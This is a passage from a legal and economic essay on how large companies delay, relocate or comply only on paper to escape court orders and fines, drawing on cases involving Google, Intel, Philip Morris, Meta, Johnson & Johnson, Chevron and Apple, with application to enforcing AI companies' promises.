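Google appealed in January 2026, and the government then cross-appealed the parts of the ruling it disliked. The government argues that a court must make sure a remedy works before considering its side effects. It relies mainly on a 1961 Supreme Court decision about du Pont, a chemical company that had bought a large stake in General Motors. The trial judge had chosen a mild remedy and promised to revisit it, but the Supreme Court ordered du Pont to sell the shares, 12 years after the lawsuit began.

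The appeal court had not scheduled a hearing by 21 October 2026, when the government filed its final brief. Both sides had asked for one as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court takes about a year from the notice of appeal to decide a case, as Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) notes, so a ruling seems likely in 2027. If the government wins, Mehta will have to reconsider the payment ban at least six years after the lawsuit began.

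Google also asked Mehta to suspend its duties to share data and search results. He refused in May 2026 because the duties were still months from taking effect and so could not yet be causing Google irreparable harm. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that the government must give 45 days' notice before any rival gets access, so that Google can ask again.

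### The refusal to break up Google's advertising business

In the ad tech case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied together the software that publishers use to manage their advertising space and AdX, the exchange on which advertisers bid for it. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell both, but on 2 September 2026 she refused to order the sales.

Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, gives the judge's reasons for not ordering a break-up. The judge thought a break-up was too complex, and expected rules on data sharing and on connecting to rival products to achieve the same result. She agreed with Google that courts don't order sales in cases about tying. The government had not lined up a buyer. She also thought AI might disrupt the market for website advertising anyway, though she accepted that it had made less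 headway there than in search.

Google must let its publisher software work as well with rival exchanges as it does with AdX. The government asked for a 15-year order, but this one lasts six, and Montoya expects setting it up to take about one of them. She also objects that the judge gave little weight to evidence that Google had replaced old abuses with new ones and had violated remedies in other countries. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, went further, saying the judge had found an illegal monopoly and then decided to do nothing about it (Liedtke and Ortutay, 2026, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*). That is too harsh, since even Montoya calls the rules a good first step. Her complaint about the buyer seems fair, though. Interested companies told the court that they could not commit to buying AdX before inspecting it, which any buyer would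 want to do.

Delay in the government's case can also delay other cases. Newspapers and other website publishers are relying on the government's win to sue Google for damages in New York. Google wants to pause their trial during its appeal. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that the publishers have asked the judge to refuse.

### Google Shopping and Intel

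The European Commission fines companies itself, and they can then appeal to the EU's General Court and after that to the Court of Justice. In 2010 the Commission began investigating whether Google pushed rival price-comparison sites down its search results. It spent several years negotiating over changes Google offered, and in June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion. Google lost its first appeal in 2021 and its last in September 2024.

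Google gave a bank guarantee instead of paying the fine immediately, and paid about $3 billion, including interest, only after losing its appeals. Under EU rules, a company that does this pays interest at 1.5 percentage points above the European Central Bank's main lending rate, which was zero in 2017. Seven years at 1.5% cut the real cost of the fine by about 43% for a company that can earn 10% on its money, or by about 21% for one that can earn 5%. However, the appeals did not suspend the Commission's order to change the search results, and Google made changes within the 90-day deadline.

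Intel's case ended differently. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker €1.06 billion for paying computer makers to favour its chips over those of its smaller rival AMD. Most of the case concerned loyalty rebates, which are discounts for customers that bought all or nearly all of their chips from Intel. A smaller part concerned payments to three manufacturers to delay or restrict particular AMD-based computers. The General Court upheld the decision in full in 2014. According to LexBlog, the Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2017 because the lower court had not checked the Commission's analysis of whether the rebates could drive out an equally efficient competitor. The General Court then checked the analysis, found it flawed, and annulled the whole fine in 2022.

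The Commission then fined Intel €376 million for the payments alone. In December 2025, 18 years after the payments ended, the General Court reduced the fine to €237 million, partly because few computers were involved (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market*, 2025).

Intel paid the original fine at the start, so it lost the use of the money during the long case. The Commission returned the fine in 2022 with €38 million in interest, and Intel sued for €593 million more. The two sides settled for €515 million (Crofts 2025, *Intel gets EUR515 million from EU Commission over annulled fine interest*). The settlement is more than twice the fine that now stands, but it comes to only about 4% a year on the original fine, without compounding. If Intel could have earned 10% a year on the money, it would have made about €2.4 billion. Low interest rates, which reward companies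 for delaying payment of debts they owe, also undercompensate companies that paid fines they didn't owe.

### Orders that arrive after the market has moved

Interest can make up for a late payment, but nothing similar exists for a late order. Rules that open a market in 2026 don't help competitors that have already closed. Neeva, a search engine founded by a former Google executive, built its own index and could answer 60% of queries from it. It closed in 2023, a few months before the search trial began. Mehta later found that it had failed partly because Google's contracts kept it out of the best places to reach users. Foundem, a British price-comparison site that had complained about Google in 2009, shut down in 2016, a year before the fine.

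Delay does not always favour the incumbent. AMD recovered without much help from the Commission, and by the time of the 2025 judgment it was worth more than Intel. In the search case, the government fears that delay will favour Google. In its October brief it argues that AI products threaten Google's dominance now, but that the opportunity may close if Google can keep paying for default positions while the courts deliberate. Mehta drew the opposite conclusion from the same competition when he allowed the payments to continue. Investors haven't been put off. Liedtke and Ortutay report that Alphabet's shares rose 45% in the year after his remedies ruling, adding $1.3 trillion to its value, though enthusiasm about AI probably explains much of the rise.

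Late orders are a particular problem for safety promises. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. A judge would decide on remedies in June 2030 if the case moved at the pace of the ad tech case, or in September 2031 if it moved at the pace of the search case. By then, OpenAI will presumably have replaced every model in the complaint several times over.

### Making delay less profitable

Judges can act before trial. In American courts, a claimant who wants a preliminary injunction generally has to show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause harm money cannot repair. Elon Musk asked for one to stop OpenAI's restructuring. In March 2025 the judge refused but offered him an early trial, and OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, six months before the trial began.

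Competition authorities in Europe can issue interim orders themselves. The Commission did so against the chipmaker Broadcom in October 2019, four months after opening its investigation, and told it to stop using exclusive terms with six customers. Broadcom later promised to give up such terms, and the Commission closed the case without a fine. The order came quickly, but the Commission had not used the power for 18 years. National authorities sometimes move about as fast. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp, five months after opening its case.

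Interim orders are less useful for collecting a debt. In *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that federal judges cannot freeze a company's assets before judgment just to make sure it can pay an ordinary claim for money. English judges can, if they see a real risk that the company will put its assets out of reach.

After the judgment, a claimant in an American court can normally start collecting unless the company posts an appeal bond, in which an insurer or bank guarantees payment if the appeal fails. This requirement can give the claimant strong leverage. In 1985 a Texas jury ordered the oil company Texaco to pay its rival Pennzoil $10.5 billion for interfering with a merger. Texaco could not get a bond that large, went into bankruptcy in 1987, and settled for $3 billion.

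Legislatures have since limited appeal bonds. Texas now caps them at $25 million, about 0.1 per cent of a $20 billion judgment. Federal judges can also excuse a company from posting a bond if it can obviously pay, so the richest companies may not need one. Without a bond, the claimant can rely only on the company's wealth, which may have moved or shrunk by the end of the appeal.

A contract can set its own interest rate. The penalty rule would probably stop the parties from choosing 19%, but compound interest slightly above what the company pays its lenders should be enforceable and would remove most of the profit from delay. A fixed rate would require the drafters to predict how profitable money will be to the company decades later, so a rate tied to the company's borrowing costs at the time would be safer.

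The best evidence that courts can be quick comes from Delaware. In April 2022 Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion, and in July he tried to back out. Four days later Twitter sued in the Court of Chancery, a Delaware court that specialises in company disputes, and asked it to order him to complete the purchase. Musk wanted a trial the following February, but the judge set it for October. Musk bought the company that month, 15 weeks after the lawsuit began. Twitter had a signed contract that expressly allowed it to ask for such an order, and the judge had little to decide beyond whether Musk had a valid excuse. A court could probably handle a profit-sharing formula with audited accounts about as quickly. A claim that a company neglected safety would need far more evidence and would be more like the Google cases.

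An early trial doesn't guarantee that the rest of the case will move quickly. The ad tech case went to trial within 20 months, compared with 35 for the search case, partly because the Virginia court that heard it is known for its speed. But the judge then took longer to go from finding a monopoly to ordering a remedy than Mehta did in the search case.

### The case for a slow answer

Intel's annulled fine is the strongest argument for allowing long appeals. The Commission made a serious error over the rebates, and it took two rounds in the courts to expose it. In 2022 the General Court also annulled a €997 million fine on the chip designer Qualcomm, because the Commission had failed to keep proper records of some of its interviews and had made mistakes in its analysis. An overseer that could collect fines immediately and never have to repay them would have less reason to be careful.

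Demanding full security can also harm the people it is meant to protect. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and to post a $12 billion bond if it wanted to appeal. The company warned that the bond might bankrupt it. Dozens of state attorneys general, whose states depended on its yearly payments under the tobacco settlement, supported its request for a smaller bond, and the judge reduced it. In 2005 the Illinois Supreme Court threw out the judgment. Requiring the full bond could have bankrupted the company over money it turned out not to owe.

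Google argues that handing over its search data could expose users' private information and harm advertisers. A court can order money returned after an appeal, but it could not make rivals unlearn the data if Google won after they had received it. That is a good reason for a judge to wait before enforcing the data-sharing part of the order, but not for delaying the ban on exclusive contracts, because Google could sign them again if it won.

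## Choosing the court and moving the company

A company that expects to lose in one court can try to move its case to another. It can relocate a subsidiary, its headquarters or its legal home, or open a second case in a court more likely to rule in its favor. Lawyers call this forum shopping. Most of it is legal, and some of it is hard to tell from ordinary planning, since a company that operates in 40 countries has to choose one for its headquarters. In terms of the breach inequality, the company pays extra legal fees (L) to lower its chance of ever paying (p).

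### A Hong Kong owner for an Australian business

Kevin Rudd, Australia's prime minister, announced plain cigarette packaging on 29 April 2010. No treaty allowed Philip Morris's American or Swiss companies to sue Australia before arbitrators, but Australia's 1993 treaty with Hong Kong allowed Hong Kong companies to do so. In January 2011 Philip Morris asked Australia's foreign investment office for permission to put its Australian business under Philip Morris Asia, a Hong Kong company. The application did not mention a treaty claim, and the office raised no objection. Philip Morris Asia acquired the shares on 23 February 2011, according to Dorsey's *Philip Morris Asia Ltd HK v Commonwealth Australia* (2016). It began arbitration that November, on the day Parliament passed the packaging law. It wanted Australia to withdraw the law or pay at least US$4.2 billion, according to Packaging News'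 *Plain packaging stoush comes to a bitter end* (2017).

The three arbitrators unanimously refused to hear the claim. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* (2015), they accepted that a company may restructure to gain treaty protection against disputes in general. An earlier tribunal, for example, had no objection to Mobil putting a Dutch company above its investments in Venezuela, as far as future disputes were concerned. But a company abuses the treaty if it restructures when a specific dispute is foreseeable, meaning there is a reasonable prospect that the state will take the step the company would sue over. The state does not have to prove that the company acted in bad faith.

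Philip Morris said it had restructured for tax and business reasons. But it did not call any of the decision-makers as witnesses, and its internal documents did not explain the business case in any detail. The arbitrators concluded that the treaty claim was the main reason for the move and possibly the only one.

This test does little to stop companies that move early. If Philip Morris had made the same transfer a few years before Rudd's announcement, its claim would probably have gone ahead. An AI company that promises today to share its profits may have decades to move before anyone can foresee a particular dispute about the promise. The company could then bring a treaty claim against a state that passed a law to enforce the promise, though the claim would not cancel the promise itself.

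Australia never had to defend plain packaging in the arbitration, but it still spent almost A$24 million on outside legal fees and arbitration costs. A legal publication spent two years on a freedom of information case to get the blacked-out figures, according to Sydney Business Insights. Philip Morris paid only half of this, about US$8.4 million, according to Law360's *Philip Morris Paid Half Of Australia's Arbitration Costs*.

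In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Final Award Regarding Costs*, the arbitrators agreed that a state should not, in principle, have to pay to defend itself against an abusive claim. But Australia had also argued, despite a letter from its own office, that it had never validly admitted the investment. It lost that argument, which took up much of the hearing, so the arbitrators reduced the costs it could recover.

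### Regulated from Dublin

Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the European Union deals mainly with the data-protection regulator of the country where it has its main European base. For Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn, that is the Irish Data Protection Commission. The big American companies came to Ireland largely for its low corporate tax, many of them before the GDPR existed, but the rule gives a company a reason to make sure its office there qualifies as its main base. In January 2019 France fined Google €50 million, reasoning that it could act because Google's Irish office did not yet make the decisions about users' data. Google's Irish company took over that responsibility the next day, as Google had already planned.

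The Data Protection Commission's *Fines* lists every penalty the Irish regulator has imposed. By April 2026 the total was €4.04 billion, of which the regulator had collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. Eleven fines on Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn make up nearly all of the uncollected amount, and the companies are appealing against every one. Under Irish law a fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, and an appeal blocks collection. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, has not yet paid a €225 million fine from August 2021.

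The regulator imposed more than €530 million in fines in 2025 and had collected €125,000 of that by January, all from a public body that runs schools and training in Dublin, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). The backlog is due more to Irish court procedure than to the regulator's attitude. The courts may uphold the fines, but the companies have the use of the money until then.

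The regulator's draft decisions show its attitude more clearly. Other countries' regulators can object to a draft, and if they can't settle the disagreement, it goes to a vote of the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit. The Irish regulator must follow the Board's decision. The table gives four cases in which the Board overruled it.

| Company and date of decision | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
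|---|---|---|
| Twitter, December 2020 | Up to €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, August 2021 | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook and Instagram (advertising), December 2022 | Up to €59 million | €390 million |
| Meta (data sent to the US), May 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

The draft fines total at most €110 million and the final fines €1.8 billion, more than 16 times as much. In the advertising case, the Board also rejected the Irish regulator's view that Meta could rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for personalised advertising. It told the regulator to investigate further. The regulator sued over that instruction and lost in January 2025. So a base in Dublin did not protect Meta from large fines, but Meta has paid only €17 million of the €2.8 billion the Irish regulator has imposed.

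### Leaving Delaware

An American company's legal home is the state whose law governs the relations between its directors and shareholders, even if the company has no office there. About two thirds of the 500 largest American companies have their legal home in Delaware. A company can usually move its legal home with a shareholder vote.

In January 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, worth about $56 billion. Musk moved the legal home of SpaceX to Texas within weeks, and Tesla's shareholders voted in June to move Tesla there too. Dropbox and Roblox have since chosen Nevada and Coinbase has chosen Texas, but most large companies have stayed in Delaware.

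TripAdvisor had already decided in 2023 to move to Nevada. Some shareholders sued to stop the move, arguing that the directors and the controlling shareholder wanted to escape future lawsuits. In February 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court let the move go ahead because there was no particular lawsuit to escape. The arbitrators drew a similar line for Philip Morris, and both rulings favour companies that move early.

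A month later, Delaware's legislature changed the law through a bill, SB 21. Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended SB 21 for the state, writes that it passed amid concern that companies might relocate, and that officials stressed the need to protect revenue from company fees. Those fees make up at least a quarter of Delaware's income.

SB 21 protects directors and controlling shareholders who have a conflict of interest in a deal from damages and court orders if an informed committee of disinterested directors, or a vote of disinterested minority shareholders, approved the deal (Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*, 2026). The law also limits shareholders' demands for internal documents and applies to past deals as well as new ones, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026). Klehr Harrison's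 *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) traces the change to rulings such as *Match Group*, which had exposed more of these deals to the courts' strictest review.

Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously upheld SB 21 in February 2026, two months after it restored Musk's pay package. *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, presents both rulings as protecting Delaware's pro-business reputation. With SB 21 upheld, companies that never left Delaware got a more lenient law at almost no cost.

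SB 21 does not change the attorney general's power over charities, which matters most for OpenAI. Moving to another state does not cancel a company's contracts either, so Tesla owes its lenders the same in Texas as it did in Delaware. A promise that exists only in a company's charter is less secure, because the move brings a new charter and a different state's law. That is a good reason to also put the promise in a contract with an outsider, as OpenAI did with California.

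### A bankruptcy for one subsidiary

By October 2021 about 38,000 people had sued Johnson & Johnson, saying its talc powder had given them cancer, which the company denies. Texas law lets a company split in two and decide which half takes which debts. Johnson & Johnson split its consumer business this way. One new company took the products, and the other, LTL Management, took the talc claims along with a funding guarantee worth about $61.5 billion. Two days later LTL filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina.

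Bankruptcy automatically pauses lawsuits against the bankrupt company. Here the judges extended the pause to Johnson & Johnson, which was worth more than $400 billion and was not bankrupt. The manoeuvre is known as the Texas two-step.

The choice of North Carolina mattered because its federal courts make it hard for creditors to get a bankruptcy dismissed. Georgia-Pacific, a solvent paper company, put its asbestos claims into a subsidiary's bankruptcy there in 2017, and eight years later the courts still had not dismissed the case. But the North Carolina judge sent LTL's case to New Jersey, where Johnson & Johnson has its headquarters. In January 2023 the appeal court for that region ordered the case dismissed, reasoning that a company with a guarantee of $61.5 billion was not in financial distress.

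LTL filed again about two hours after the dismissal took effect, with a smaller guarantee and an offer of $8.9 billion. The judge dismissed that case in July 2023. In 2024 Johnson & Johnson tried once more in Houston with a new subsidiary, Red River Talc. The judge there rejected the plan in March 2025, partly because of irregularities in the claimants' vote. The company gave up on bankruptcy, reversed about $7 billion it had set aside for the settlement, and went back to fighting the claims in ordinary courts.

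All three attempts failed, but the first two stopped almost all talc trials for most of two years. Many of the claimants had ovarian cancer, and some died before they could get a trial.

### Chevron and Ecuador

Texaco produced oil in the Ecuadorian Amazon from the 1960s until the early 1990s, in a joint venture that Ecuador's state oil company came to control. In 1993 residents sued Texaco in New York for dumping toxic waste into rivers. Texaco argued that the case belonged in Ecuador. To persuade the judge, it agreed to accept the jurisdiction of the Ecuadorian courts and offered to pay any judgment there, keeping only the limited defences that New York law allows against foreign judgments. The American courts then dismissed the case.

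Chevron merged with Texaco in 2001 and later denied that these promises bound it. In *Republic of Ecuador v. Chevron* (2011), the Second Circuit, the federal appeal court in New York, held that they did, and observed that dropping "Texaco" from the company's name had not changed its obligations.

In 2003 the residents sued again, this time in Lago Agrio, an Ecuadorian oil town, on behalf of about 30,000 people. In February 2011 the court there ordered Chevron to pay $8.6 billion, or twice that if it did not apologise. Ecuador's highest court later removed the penalty for not apologising.

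By then Chevron had started two other cases. In 2009 it began treaty arbitration against Ecuador. The residents, who had no part in the arbitration, asked the New York courts to stop it as a breach of Texaco's promises, but the appeal court saw no conflict between the arbitration and their lawsuit in Ecuador. In February 2011 Chevron also sued the residents and their American lawyer, Steven Donziger, in New York under an anti-racketeering law.

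The New York judge found that the residents' side had obtained the judgment through bribery, coercion and fraud. The Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *Chevron Corp. v. Donziger* (2016), sets out his findings that their team had controlled a supposedly neutral court expert, had consultants write his report, then written the judgment and bribed the Ecuadorian judge to sign it. The appeal court upheld an order that forbids Donziger and two of the residents to enforce the judgment in the United States and gives Chevron anything they collect on it elsewhere. The order did not invalidate the judgment in Ecuador. In 2018 the treaty arbitrators also found that the residents' representatives had ghostwritten the judgment, and held that Ecuador had denied Chevron justice.

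Donziger's supporters dispute this account. His appeal brief, Gupta Wessler (2014), argues that Chevron got out of the New York courts by promising to satisfy an Ecuadorian judgment and then broke its word. Amazon Watch (2017), an environmental group, told the US Supreme Court that Alberto Guerra, a witness whom Chevron paid, later admitted lying on the stand. Amazon Watch has since said that the judgment remains valid because Ecuador's Constitutional Court confirmed it and no arbitrators can overturn it. Inside Climate News' *Latest Twist in Chevron’s Amazon Pollution Saga* reports that the lawyers either denied the alleged acts or said they weren't illegal in Ecuador at the time, and that Chevron never denied Texaco's pollution. Chevron answers that Texaco cleaned up its share and that Ecuador's government released it from further claims in 1998.

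The fraud finding is hard to dismiss. On appeal, Donziger and the two residents did not argue that the evidence was insufficient, and the arbitrators reached the same conclusion about who wrote the judgment. But the fraud doesn't show that the residents had no case. No court has used untainted evidence to decide how much Chevron owes them, and 33 years after they first sued, they have received nothing from the company.

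Chevron told the arbitrators that it had spent $794 million on legal fees because of Ecuador's breaches. The racketeering suit accounted for $323 million of this and took about 574,000 hours of work, or nearly 290 years for one person. *Chevron to collect over USD 200 million in decade-old arbitration*, a critical account from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, reports that the arbitrators allowed 15% of the cost of that suit. They accepted that Chevron might have wanted to bankrupt its opponents or deter other plaintiffs, but did not decide whether it did. Donziger lost his licence to practise law and spent most of three years under house arrest or in prison for contempt.

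In November 2025, arbitrators awarded Chevron $180 million plus $40 million in interest (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Chevron Corporation (USA), Texaco Petroleum Company (USA) v The Republic of Ecuador*, 2025). They also found that Ecuador had still not obeyed their 2018 order to make the judgment unenforceable. In July 2026, Chevron asked a federal court in Washington to enforce the award, by then a claim for $224.3 million (Alvear, 2026, in *Chevron demanda a Ecuador en EE. UU. para cobrar un laudo arbitral*).

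IISD estimates that Chevron is still about $600 million out of pocket. That is 7% of the $8.6 billion it avoided paying, so fighting was worth the money. A company that legitimately owed the money would have the same financial reason to fight, but it would be much less likely to win without evidence that the judgment was obtained by fraud.

### Tying the promise down

An exclusive-jurisdiction clause in a contract names one court as the only place where the parties may sue. In *Atlantic Marine* (2013) the US Supreme Court told federal judges to enforce such clauses in all but the most exceptional cases. English judges can also order a party to drop a foreign lawsuit that breaches an agreement about where to resolve disputes. In 2024 the UK Supreme Court upheld an order of this kind against RusChemAlliance, a Russian company that had sued the Italian bank UniCredit in Russia despite agreeing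 to arbitrate in Paris. A Russian court then threatened UniCredit with a €250 million penalty unless it got the order lifted, and in 2025 the English judges lifted it at UniCredit's request. An exclusive-jurisdiction clause is therefore of limited use against a company whose assets and allies are in another country.

The clause also binds only the parties to the contract, and it may not cover treaty claims. Texaco's promise to accept Ecuador's courts did not stop Chevron's arbitration, and tribunals are reluctant to read general wording as giving up treaty rights. In a better clause, the firm would expressly give up any treaty claim over the promise, and its parent company and main subsidiaries would sign too.

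Governments can make it pointless to move headquarters by regulating any company that sells in their market. The European Commission itself supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, and the developers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Wherever these companies have their headquarters, they can escape this supervision only by giving up their European customers.

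That kind of pressure can work quickly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and brought it back four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. Italy could act alone because OpenAI did not yet have a European base. By the time the regulator finished its investigation in December 2024, OpenAI had set one up in Dublin, and Italy passed the file to the Irish regulator. A small market has much less leverage than Italy even without such a handover, because a company may leave.

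Courts treat each company in a group as a separate legal person, with rare exceptions. In 2018, Ontario's appeal court refused to let the Ecuadorian residents collect from Chevron's Canadian subsidiary because the subsidiary did not owe the money. When setting fines, EU law generally treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as a single business, so the maximum fine depends on the whole group's sales.

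A contract can get a similar result by having the parent guarantee the promise. In the talc case, the guarantee defeated the first bankruptcy because it made LTL too rich to claim financial distress. A Windfall Clause with a parent guarantee would therefore give the claimant a richer debtor and make it harder for the firm to leave the obligation in a subsidiary and put that subsidiary into bankruptcy.

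## Orders that are obeyed only on paper

A company can lose in the right court, run out of appeals, and still avoid doing what the judge ordered. This is easiest with an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The company has to redesign its own products or contracts, which it knows far better than the judge does, and it can often find a change that fits the words of the order and costs it very little.

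Federal judges in the United States must describe in reasonable detail what an injunction forbids or requires, but they normally don't check whether the company obeys. The side that won watches the company and goes back to the judge if it sees a violation. To prove contempt, which means disobeying a court order, the winner must show by clear and convincing evidence that the company failed to take all reasonable steps to obey a specific and definite order. That standard of proof is higher than in an ordinary civil case and lower than in a criminal trial.

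The judge usually responds first by spelling out the order more precisely. If that fails, the judge can impose a fine that grows daily until the company obeys, or make it compensate the other side. Both sanctions are civil, but a fixed fine for past disobedience is a criminal punishment, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and, if the fine is large, a jury. In *International Union, United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the US Supreme Court threw out $52 million in fines that a Virginia judge had imposed on a miners' union for breaking a strike injunction, because no jury had heard the case. A judge can also refer a company and its executives to prosecutors, who decide whether to bring charges.

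### Apple's 27%

Apple normally keeps 30% of the price of digital goods sold inside iPhone apps, and its rules used to forbid developers from pointing customers to cheaper ways to pay. In September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic Games's antitrust claims but found that this rule broke California's Unfair Competition Law. She ordered Apple to stop "prohibiting" developers from including "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that lead to other ways of paying, wording she took almost directly from Apple's rule.

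The order took effect in January 2024, after Apple's appeals failed. Apple dropped the old rule and allowed links, but charged developers up to 27% of whatever a customer bought within seven days of following one. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in the later appeal, *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (Smith, 2025), a link could not look like a button, had to use one of five set phrases, and could not appear on the pages where customers were choosing what to buy. Customers who clicked a link saw a warning that Apple was not responsible for the privacy or security of purchases on the web.

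Suppose a customer spends $10. Through Apple's payment system the developer keeps $7. Through a link, it pays Apple $2.70 and also has to pay a card processor. If processing costs 5%, the developer keeps $6.80, less than if it had never offered the link. Some customers will also give up on the way, which Apple called "breakage". If a share b of them abandon the purchase, linking pays only when

(1 − b)(1 − f − c) > 0.70

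where f is Apple's fee and c is the cost of processing. With no fee and processing at 5%, a developer could lose about a quarter of these customers and still come out ahead. With a 27% fee it could not afford to lose any. By May 2024, 34 of roughly 136,000 developers had applied to use the links.

Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), its request for a Supreme Court hearing, reprints the contempt order, which describes two plans that Apple's staff compared in May 2023. One charged no fee but restricted where links could appear, and staff expected it to cost Apple between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars in revenue. The other charged 27% with few restrictions, and they expected it to cost tens of millions, because only the largest developers might use it. Apple adopted the fee from the second plan and the restrictions from the first. Bumble, which runs a dating app,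 had told Apple in May 2023 that processing payments cost developers more than the 3% they would save.

Outsiders could see little of this. Epic complained to the judge in March 2024, and at a hearing that May the judge began to suspect that Apple had made up its justifications for use in the lawsuit. She ordered Apple to hand over every document about the decision. Apple claimed legal privilege over more than a third of the relevant documents, then withdrew about 42% of those claims after a magistrate judge found most of a sample unjustified. Apple had presented a consultant's report as the basis for its fee, but the documents showed that it had picked the fee in July 2023, about six months before the report's date. They also showed that employees chose the words "external website" for the warning because the phrase sounded scary.

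On 30 April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in civil contempt. She found that it had understood the order and had chosen the most anticompetitive response available to protect its revenue. Phil Schiller, a senior executive, had argued for complying, she wrote, but Tim Cook, the chief executive, had listened to the finance team. She found that a vice-president of finance had lied under oath and asked federal prosecutors to consider criminal contempt. She banned Apple from charging any fee on linked purchases and from interfering with links in five other ways.

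None of these six restrictions was a fine for Apple's 15 months of disobedience. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, thought compensation was probably impossible because nobody could count the purchases customers would otherwise have made through Epic. Apple therefore put its future fees at risk by disobeying but, at least in this case, kept the fees it had already collected.

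The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in December 2025. The judges compared Apple's fee to Maryland's attempt, two centuries ago, to tax a national bank that it had no power to ban. They held that Apple had violated the order's wording by banning visible buttons and limiting developers to set phrases. They assumed that the other design restrictions, such as the warning screen, might have complied with the wording, but held that Apple had still disobeyed the order because it had designed them to defeat it.

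But the Ninth Circuit reversed the ban on all fees. A civil sanction must let the company end it by complying, which a permanent ban does not do. The 2021 order had also prohibited only fees so high that no sensible developer would use the links. The court sent the case back for Gonzalez Rogers to work out what Apple can charge, and suggested limiting the fee to Apple's necessary costs plus some payment for its intellectual property. It said Apple should charge nothing until she approves a fee.

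This should make delay expensive for Apple, but Epic Games told the appeal court that most developers are waiting for the appeals to finish before adding links, so most purchases still go through Apple's system.

### The letter and the spirit

On 30 June 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to hear Apple's appeal. The court's notice of the decision, *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc.* (2026), limits the case to whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the injunction doesn't address what the company did. The court declined to consider the same question in 2015.

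In an order that Apple (2026) attached to a request for a stay, the Ninth Circuit said Apple had not convinced it that appeal courts really disagree on the legal question. The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over the App Store contempt finding in the term that began in October (Constantin, 2026). Epic filed its main brief on 13 November, and the court had not ruled by early December.

Apple argues that because contempt is a severe sanction, a company should have fair warning from the order of exactly what it must not do. The Ninth Circuit conceded that the order's text "does not address commissions at all". Apple says that four other federal appeal courts look only at an order's wording, and it gives one good example. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a judge blocked the Interior Department's temporary ban on deepwater drilling. The department soon issued a new ban that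 was much the same, and the judge held the department in contempt. The appeal court reversed him because his order had covered only the first ban. Apple argues that a judge who finds a gap in an order should amend it for the future, not punish the company for using the gap.

Apple has some support from the federal government. The Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, backed neither side but rejected the "spirit" standard, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's Epic arguments* (2026).

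Epic answers that Apple's rule would produce "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole", according to Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*. Apple would try one scheme, wait for the judge to forbid it, and then try another, keeping the profits of each. The Supreme Court had the same worry in *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper* (1949), where it held an employer in contempt for underpaying its workers through schemes that the injunction did not name. Apple replies that the *McComb* injunction expressly forbade any violation of the wage law, so the schemes did break its terms. Epic also disputes the premise of the appeal, arguing in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that Apple broke the text of the order, while Apple (2026) insists that the text barred only "specific and defined conduct".

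Thirty-two states and the District of Columbia, led by Utah, have asked the Supreme Court to uphold the contempt ruling against Apple, as have Spotify and Microsoft (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*). State attorneys general rely on injunctions to enforce consumer and competition law, and those injunctions, including any that California wins against OpenAI, would be easier to evade if they covered only the conduct they named.

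The "spirit" test is probably broader than Epic needs. A landlord who allows dogs for an extra $10,000 a month has not really allowed dogs, and "prohibiting" links can include charging so much that nobody uses them. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court said contempt is proper when there is "no fair ground of doubt" that the conduct was wrongful. Apple had fair grounds to think it could charge something, and the Ninth Circuit agrees that it can. But Apple can much less easily claim fair doubt about a fee that its own staff expected to keep developers from using the links. Even if the justices reject the "spirit" test, the contempt finding could be upheld on the injunction's text, most easily for the buttons and set phrases.

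The ruling may matter less to Apple than to later defendants. Epic Games (2026) says that Gonzalez Rogers intends to amend the injunction whether or not the contempt finding stands. She refused to pause work on a fee during the appeal, but the Supreme Court briefly paused that work in August, according to Law360's *Apple Gets Brief Pause In App Store Case From High Court*.

### Who was watching

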